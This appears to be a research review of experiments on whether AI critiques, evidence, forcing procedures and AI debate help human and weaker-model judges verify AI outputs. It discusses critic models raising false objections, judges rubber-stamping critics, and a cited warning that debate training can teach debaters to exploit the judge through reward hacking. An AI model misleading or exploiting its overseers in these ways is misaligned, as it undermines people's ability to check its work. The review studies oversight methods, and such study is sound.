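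Fok and Weld listed 29 results from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and each time people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat both. It did in the remaining three, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Successfully predicting new results would be stronger evidence.

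The more recent experiments fit the theory only partly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking facts could read documents with evidence about each claim. Those who also received an explanation said they used it, but they did not rely on the AI significantly more or less than people without one. Most people without an explanation said they used the documents. In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who had both the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. They could check the explanation against the passages, but reading ten passages took effort, and the necessary evidence was sometimes missing.

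On this account, a critique should improve verdicts when checking the flaw it describes is much easier than searching for flaws. The judge must know enough to do the check. Even then, the critic may correctly say the work is flawed but describe a flaw that isn't there. A judge who correctly rejects that objection may then accept the work despite its real flaw. To avoid this, the judge has to search the work again, so the critique saves no time.

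### The same objection in two forms

Gemini 3.8 Flash falsely objected that a shift in the four-bit multiplier would cut off the top bits. This example shows how much the form of a critique could matter. Suppose a critic made the same objection by giving an input that would fail if the objection were true: "Multiply 15 by 8. The module will return 8 instead of 120."

In binary, 15 is 1111. Shifting it three places to the left gives 1111000, which is 120. If the module kept only the last four bits, it would be left with 1000, which is 8. A judge who knows none of this can still dismiss the objection within minutes by multiplying 15 by 8 and running a simulation to confirm that the module returns 120.

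Suppose the critic instead writes, "In Verilog, shifting a four-bit value produces a four-bit result, so this code loses the top bits." This sounds like expert knowledge, and it is true in some contexts. But the critic omits the rule that Verilog uses the destination's eight-bit width here. A judge who has never heard of that rule has no reason to look for it. The judge could still use a test like the first critic's, but would have to think of it and decide it was worth the time.

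If fluency is what persuades people, the two critiques should be about equally persuasive when equally well written. If effort matters most, the judge will probably run the first critic's test, but will investigate the second objection only when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. If an explanation helps only when it makes checking possible, only the first critique is likely to help a judge who doesn't know the rule.

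If the module did return 8, that failing input would prove it was flawed. A passing test proves less, because it refutes this objection without showing that the module works for every other pair of numbers.

Tests can also mislead when the critic is wrong about what the work should do. Suppose a critic invents a plausible rule about how a circuit should reset and suggests a test for it. A correct circuit may fail that test, as the critic predicted, and a judge who doesn't compare the rule with the specification could reject the circuit with more confidence than before. An obviously false rule, such as one requiring a multiplier to return zero whenever its inputs are equal, would fool nobody.

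## Which kinds of help improve a judge's accuracy?

In a large Google DeepMind study, people judged factual claims more accurately when an AI showed them evidence, but not when it also told them what to conclude. Once they had more practice, even the evidence stopped helping. Other researchers have changed the procedure, for example by having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Such changes can stop people from following wrong advice, but some also make them reject more good advice. None of these experiments had people use a critique to judge someone else's work, but they suggest ways of using critics that are worth testing.

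### Sending the hard cases to people

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained people judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers trained an AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to split each sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and explain whether the quotations supported each claim. The checker then gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that reached this verdict as the checker's confidence.

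The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were correct 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several workers was correct on 80.6% of the sentences.

The checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which gives a reason to involve people that the figures above do not give on their own. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the checker achieved alone.

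Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The method also needs an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, which they warn is hard to achieve. Nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, and the published percentages imply that it made about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, slightly more than the 111 mistakes it made on the 280 hard ones.

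### Nine kinds of help

The researchers then tested whether the same AI could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They assigned workers to ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different version of the checker's output.

In one of the paper's examples, the checker's evidence includes a statement that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and a database entry of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. The checker reasons from these that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C and gives the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence. In the experiment, one group saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected quotations. Other groups saw various combinations of the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a one-round debate, made up of two outputs arguing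 for opposite verdicts. Everyone who received help also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

Only the search results with selected quotations made a statistically significant difference, raising individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. (The paper's main chart gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but its statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits its other figures.) Workers who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations.

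| Workers' accuracy on hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Workers who saw the quotations without the AI's verdict could not defer to it, but the table still divides their answers by whether the verdict was right.

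### Why the gains and losses cancelled

The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 hard sentences and wrong on about 111. With its reasoning and verdicts, a typical worker would judge about 25 more of the 169 correctly than without help, but about 18 fewer of the 111. The net gain of about 7 sentences is too small to distinguish from chance. With quotations alone, the worker would judge about 14 more of the 169 correctly than without help, and no fewer of the 111.

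The routing made this cancellation more likely. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was wrong about one time in eight, so a worker who followed it would usually benefit. On the hard sentences routed to people, the AI was wrong two times in five. If workers responded the same way to the advice on every sentence, reasoning and verdicts would raise their accuracy by about 11 points on the full set, compared with 2.5 on the hard sentences. Developers therefore need to test help on the cases that judges will receive.

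The quotations may have been harmless partly because they were often sound. An AI can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict and did not check whether the quotations themselves were misleading. The result therefore does not show that people can resist misleading evidence.

The debate avoided the harm that the reasoning and verdicts did when the AI was wrong, much as opposing explanations did in Si and colleagues' experiment. But it didn't help when the AI was right. Workers shown the debate were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below the unaided group. They may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as the next longest kind of help. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

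Paying workers for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. The researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided workers were right 67.1% of the time with this offer and 61.4% without it. But workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided workers with the same offer. Higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the AI's mistakes were easier to see in those experiments.

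Nor did the help save time. Workers took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 workers so they could take majority verdicts, which were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combining these with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% from unaided workers.

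However, the unaided verdicts came from the study's first round. Workers from earlier rounds could take part in the repeat, so practice may explain some of the extra two points.

A later round compared help with no help among more practiced workers, averaging 471 people per group. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the hard ones. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

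| Accuracy of AI and people combined, later round | |
|---|---|
| People unaided | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People with full output except confidence | 89.3% |
| People with full output including confidence | 88.9% |

Practice thus accounts for much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. It may also explain why the full output became harmful. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of the hard sentences, so as workers improved, its conclusions could correct fewer of their mistakes and overturn more of their right answers. The quotations may have become unnecessary because practiced workers could find good evidence themselves, though the study did not test this. A team that tests its critic only on new judges could keep using it long after it starts making practiced judges less accurate.

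A critic could do the same by showing evidence without saying what it proves. For the four-bit multiplier that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly rejected, the critic could run the circuit on 15 and 8, show the judge that the output was 120, and let the judge decide whether the circuit is correct. The critic would still choose what to show, and what it left out could mislead the judge.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

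*Show me the evidence* describes two main ways to reduce over-reliance. Designers can help people understand how reliable the AI is, or encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. Procedures that make people think before they accept advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, take the second approach.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these procedures with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. In the first procedure, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click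 a button to see it. For comparison, participants also answered questions with the suggestion and an explanation on screen from the start, or with no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | – | 64% | 48% |

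The last column combines the three procedures. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better or worse than waiting or asking.

The procedures helped people reject wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse on those questions than they would have without AI. Overall accuracy also did not clearly improve. Raising accuracy by 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have added nearly 5 points to overall accuracy, but it rose by only 1. By a rough calculation, people must have become less accurate when the AI was right, finding the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%, most likely because they rejected some correct suggestions.

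People also found the forcing procedures more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with the procedures and 2% without them. Among everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The people who enjoy effortful thinking still liked the procedures less than immediate suggestions.

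Deciding first may also make people reluctant to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after adjustment for which answer was correct. Only 27 people took part, and the analysis included no one who saw the advice first, so it cannot show that committing to an answer caused the reluctance. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also answered first, and they seldom switched even when they were wrong and the AI was right.

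One advantage of deciding before reading an AI's critique is that the judge must look for flaws before a clean review can suggest there are none. But a judge who has already accepted the work may then dismiss a correct objection.

### Giving a written reason

Requiring a reason for each decision produced better results in a recent classroom experiment. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students in a data science course to write a short research proposal, then instructed GPT-4.1 to make four sound and four flawed suggestions for improving each one. One flawed suggestion offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misstated what the proposed study's results would mean.

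For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 129 students to two groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the other also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Right decisions overall (calculated) | 58% | 72.5% |
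| Discrimination, d′ (calculated) | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Students accepted more sound suggestions, and although that increase could be due to chance, there was no sign that they rejected more good advice. They became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

This experiment is closer than the others to a test of critiques, because the AI proposed changes to written work. But the students were deciding how to revise their own proposals, not whether someone else's work was correct. They may have known more about the work than an outside judge would, and had more reason to defend it.

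The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to about five. Adding clicks alone seems to have achieved little. In a third group, students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did. When students had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. With written reasons, 16% did, although the difference between 31% and 16% narrowly missed statistical significance.

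Many of the students' reasons were shallow. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding". Students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of those who turned down the made-up or misapplied theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. One student asked why they would offer evidence against their own side. A judge who reasoned like this would reject true objections as readily as false ones.

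Tao and colleagues cannot say whether students benefited from putting their reasons into words or just from taking longer. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were wrong. Half the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than students would normally see. If only one in ten were flawed, the same drop in acceptance would prevent about 2 mistakes in every 100 decisions and take the same extra time.

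### Questioning the judge's own reasoning

An AI can also critique the reasons a person gives for a verdict. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested this on house prices. Participants saw eight facts about a house in Ames, Iowa, including its age, living area and kitchen quality. They predicted whether it had sold for less than $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or more, and selected the facts that supported their prediction.

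A statistical model then calculated how probable the prediction was given only those facts. To find out whether the participant had overlooked something, it added each missing fact in turn:

change in confidence = P(prediction | selected facts and one more) − P(prediction | selected facts)

The system asked about any fact that raised or lowered the probability of the person's predicted price by more than 4 percentage points. Suppose someone predicts a high price because of the living area, but a poor kitchen makes that price 10 points less likely. The system would ask how the kitchen affects the person's confidence, then show the model's estimate of the kitchen's effect and the pattern in past sales. It also questioned selected facts that weakened the prediction and presented facts that favored a different price. It never revealed the model's prediction.

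The experiment had 402 participants in four groups. The first worked unaided, the second answered these questions, the third saw the model's prediction with an explanation and a confidence score, and the fourth saw evidence for and against each price range but no prediction. The model was right about 8 of the 10 houses that participants judged with help.

| | Model's prediction shown | Own reasoning questioned |
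|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |

Tian and colleagues describe the first row as a reduction in over-reliance and the second as an increase in under-reliance. But participants whose reasoning the system questioned never saw the model's prediction, so they could not directly follow or reject it. Not knowing the prediction may explain some of the difference.

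Participants were significantly more accurate than unaided people when they saw the model's prediction or evidence for and against each price, but not when they answered the questions. The benefit from evidence is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that showing evidence without a verdict helped. The table helps explain why the questions helped so little. Over 10 houses, participants who answered them avoided about 0.25 more of the model's mistakes than people who saw the prediction, but missed about 0.63 more of its correct answers.

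They also found the task more mentally demanding, rating it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among people who saw the prediction. Of 102 participants who gave a preference or said they had none, 75 would rather have had the prediction. Some said the questions overwhelmed them or made them doubt themselves.

Agreement with the model's mistakes fell significantly only among people who knew more about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. These results come from comparisons of many subgroups, so they need confirmation. The task may have limited the benefit, because many participants were already confident about house prices and had little at stake.

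### How often the AI must be wrong

Procedures that make people reject both good and bad advice can still improve accuracy if the AI is wrong often enough. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, people who answered questions agreed with the model's right predictions 7.9 percentage points less often and with its wrong predictions 12.7 points less often. Even if they had been correct every time they avoided one of its mistakes, the questions would have made people more accurate than the prediction did only if the model was wrong more than 38% of the time. For Buçinca and colleagues' procedures, rough figures give a threshold of about 21%. Both thresholds are imprecise and would probably differ on other tasks.

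An error rate of 5% is well below both thresholds. But even an AI that is usually right may be wrong often enough to reach them when its confidence is low, just as the checker was wrong on 40% of Jain and colleagues' hard sentences. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using their procedures only where doing so is likely to improve the decision. A team could follow that advice by asking for an independent verdict or a written reason only when the AI is unsure. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would fail with a model as overconfident as Gemma 4.

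Teams could also treat a critic's objections differently from its clean reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 hardware modules, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's objections would be false, while nearly all its clean reviews would be right. Requiring a written reason before a judge acts on an objection would add work for only 157 modules, the ones where the critic is most likely to be wrong.

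## Does hearing both sides protect the judge?

In a debate, a second AI argues against the first before the judge decides. In two experiments, human judges who heard both sides gave up right answers much less often than those who heard a single AI adviser. But those advisers were wrong about half the time. When the AI was usually right, hearing both sides did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

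### Why a reply might help

A judge who reads only a critique has to think of any counterarguments without help. In a debate, another AI would supply them. An AI defending the four-bit multiplier that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly rejected, for example, could state the Verilog rule or suggest a test, and the critic would have to respond.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes debate's core premise as the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, false objections and false defenses of flawed work should usually lose once someone can answer them.

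Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge for one answer. They typically assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time.

### Debates about hidden passages

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judges lacked. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Debate helps supervise human experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people argue about hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotes from the passage. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

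Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, against 60% without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so extra skill mainly helped consultants defending wrong ones. A better-written critique could likewise do more harm when it is wrong, unless someone argues against it.

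These judges may have benefited more from the quotes than from the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage. Someone judging AI-written work can normally see the work, so a debate may add less. Carro and colleagues also cite two early experiments, from 2022, in which short debates about the same kind of passage did not make judges more accurate.

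### Keeping right answers

In two later experiments, people answered both before and after hearing the arguments, so it is possible to count how many wrong answers they corrected and how many right ones they abandoned.

Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in a debate or for one as a consultant. The researchers collected 507 judgments in five set-ups, but the main comparison uses 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

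For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. They could ask questions in both. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

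The published figures give these rates of changed answers:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, consultant | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultant | 46% | 31% |

People did not correct more of their mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy in either experiment. Debate's advantage came from people keeping answers that were already right. The columns correspond to *r* and *d* in Vasudev and colleagues' formula. At these rates, a debate would make a judge more accurate only if the judge, working alone, was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A more skilled judge might abandon fewer right answers, which would lower that threshold.

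Some of the consultancies resembled a false critique of a correct verdict. In 140 sessions, Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. The judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, since 74.7% of those who started with the wrong answer switched when the consultant argued for the right one.

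Carro and colleagues' result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its final accuracy was 57.6%, which by a rough calculation is not clearly better than guessing. It is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's 48.8%. No subject experts checked the statements. The difference in the share of right answers that people abandoned is more convincing, because it does not depend on how many right answers they had at the start.

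Rahman and colleagues had many more sessions, but from a small group of people who each judged several claims. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a consultant among judges with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points higher among skeptical judges. The smaller difference could be due to chance.

Debate also left people with a better sense of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, although they were overconfident in both. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving accuracy. After debates, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

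Combining several judges' votes may help further. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. The researchers formed these groups afterwards, from judges who had not talked to one another. In a separate set-up, people who read a debate and then discussed it together were no more accurate after the discussion than before it.

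### When the adviser is usually right

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time, which is easy to improve on. People ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in about 37% when the consultant argued against it. If people responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, their accuracy would match debate's 70.1% when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and exceed it when the consultant was right more often.

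In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested an AI just above that level. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Each person answered alone, chatted with the model and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

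People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and people who chatted without seeing both were right 69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so the second group did significantly worse than if they had copied its answers.

Recchia and colleagues had not planned to look separately at questions the model had got wrong, but when they did, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. The model's behavior complicates this result. People ended up with the right answer on 72 of these questions, but in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to supporting that answer. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways.

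Reading both arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, with no clear sign that this depended on whether the answer was right. The arguments may have made people more doubtful in general rather than better at recognizing mistakes. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. Recchia and colleagues attribute the worse score to the model being right three times out of four, which meant that people who trusted it were usually rewarded for their confidence.

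The experiment used GPT-3.5, and participants had no outside source to check. A better model might produce arguments easier to tell apart. But in 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method such as debate than with a leading model that argued for the answer it chose.

### Using an AI without judging its arguments

A person working with an AI can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never evaluates the AI's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, getting about 47 right in total. Suppose also that the AI gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the AI on the other 70, they would get 72 right.

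Recchia and colleagues think this strategy explains part of the benefit that Bowman and colleagues found when people used an unreliable chat assistant. They reanalyzed 399 of the original attempts at factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. If careful cross-examination had produced the benefit, longer conversations should have led to more accurate answers.

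Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, because people would ask more about harder questions and still get more of them wrong. The pattern did not appear on a second set of questions, about long stories that people had no time to finish. Prior knowledge would not have helped there, so the pattern's absence fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it.

The strategy works only while people know things the AI does not. If the AI in the example already knew the answers to the 30 familiar questions, the person would add nothing. When an experiment shows an overall gain, researchers therefore need to check whether judges recognized mistakes in the AI's arguments or only filled gaps in its knowledge.

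### Searching for the other side

Judges without an opposing AI can look for counterarguments themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

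The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A search that finds no mistakes does justify a little more confidence in an answer. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right and a search would expose one wrong answer in five. If the search exposes nothing, the answer is 79% likely to be right. But confidence should drop to zero when the search exposes a mistake, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

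Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But a judge who has just read a critique could make the same mistake by checking its true statements and becoming more confident in its false conclusion.

The list of questions did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in the right direction. The same model wrote both the answers and the questions, so it may have overlooked the same things in both.

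Another ten people did the research without seeing AI output, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly everyone. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, and the group is too small to show that anyone would do better without the AI. Its results do suggest that some people can find the evidence themselves if they have not first read an answer.

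### When the judge is a model

Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Most of the larger models already had many of the facts, so the arguments gave them less new information than they gave people.

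*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to testing a judge with a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and defend its solutions. A critic based on the same model then agreed or disagreed with each solution and gave reasons, and the two could reply to each other. A weaker model gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the solver.

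The table shows the change in accuracy, which the researchers published in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge*. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what the other models had written. Those rates cover only correct verdicts.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
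|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The small changes in the other two pairings could be due to chance.

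Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions must hold for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when seeing only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. With only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

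The steady rate of false rejections is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges could resist false objections, because when these critics were wrong, they mostly approved bad solutions rather than inventing flaws in good ones. A critic like GPT-4.1, which flagged more than half of the correct hardware modules, would be a much harder test.

The judges may also have checked less carefully than the table suggests. In the later post, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's verdict. Some of the drop probably occurred because questions the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. But the high rates of checking do not contradict the researchers' suspicion, because they exclude every case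 in which the judge reached the wrong verdict.

The post also added math problems, bringing the total to five successes in eight pairings. One of the new successes counts only if debate is compared with the solver's defense rather than with the solution alone. On a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, the gpt-oss judge got 0.682 after reading the solver's defense and 0.746 after a full debate. It got 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, so the critic had only undone the harm caused by the defense.

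Letting the solver and critic answer each other made almost no difference. In the three original successes, judges reached the same verdict with and without these rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit. But a reply protects a judge only when there is a false objection to answer, and these critics made few, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that judges need to hear a reply.

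### When a reply settles the argument

A reply can expose a false objection by pointing to something the judge already knows or can check. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, one side argued that the United States could not have banned supersonic passenger flights because no reliable supersonic airliner existed. The other side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembers Concorde can immediately see that the first argument fails.

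The multiplier is harder to judge. Suppose the defender explains that Verilog calculates at the width of the destination, and the critic insists that this rule does not apply to shifts. A judge who doesn't know Verilog has read two confident statements and still can't tell which is right. More argument may only add doubt unless it gives the judge something to check. If the defender proposes a test, such as multiplying 15 by 8, the judge can run it and dismiss the objection.

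That doubt can do harm. When the AI was right in fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, hearing both sides helped people much less than seeing only the AI's verdict and reasons.

When the judge is undecided, the verdict on the work depends on how they treat doubt. A judge who rejects anything doubtful will reject correct work whenever the critic can keep them unsure about a false objection. A judge who accepts work unless an objection is proved will accept flawed work if the defender can make a true objection seem uncertain. A team would need to know which kind of judge it has before adding a defender.

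A defender that must always defend the work can also mislead. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, hearing only the solver's defense made judges more likely to accept both correct and wrong solutions. A defender that was free to concede would be more informative. If it usually conceded real flaws and rarely conceded imaginary ones, then when it contested an objection, that would be evidence that the objection was false.

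Hearing both sides would protect the judge only if the defender had no incentive to contest everything. Developers create that incentive when they train AIs to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that such training will teach the debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

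## How can we measure whether critiques improve judgment?

To find out whether critiques help, a team has to compare judges' verdicts with and without critiques, on work whose quality the team already knows. It needs to measure what share of flaws judges catch, how much correct work they reject, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether they would have done better by copying the AI's verdicts. The same measurements apply when a judge hears a debate instead of a single critique.

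### An adequate experiment

Judges should see both correct and flawed work, some of it with a valid critique, some with a false one and some with none.

| | No critique | Valid critique | False critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed work** | How many flaws do judges catch alone? | Does naming the real flaw help? | Does a clean review, or an objection to the wrong thing, hide the flaw? |
| **Correct work** | How much do judges reject anyway? | Does a clean review reassure them? | Does a false alarm make them reject it? |

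A clean review, in which the critic reports no flaw, is valid if the work is correct and false if the work is flawed. Getting a clean review differs from getting no critique because the judge knows that the critic looked and found nothing.

Researchers should randomly assign which critique of a piece of work each judge sees. If they used only the critique that a critic happened to write, many false objections would fall on confusing work, which people tend to misjudge even without a critique. Showing the same correct program to some judges with a false objection and to others without one removes that problem. The objections should still come from real critics, since one invented by a researcher may be easier or harder to recognize as false.

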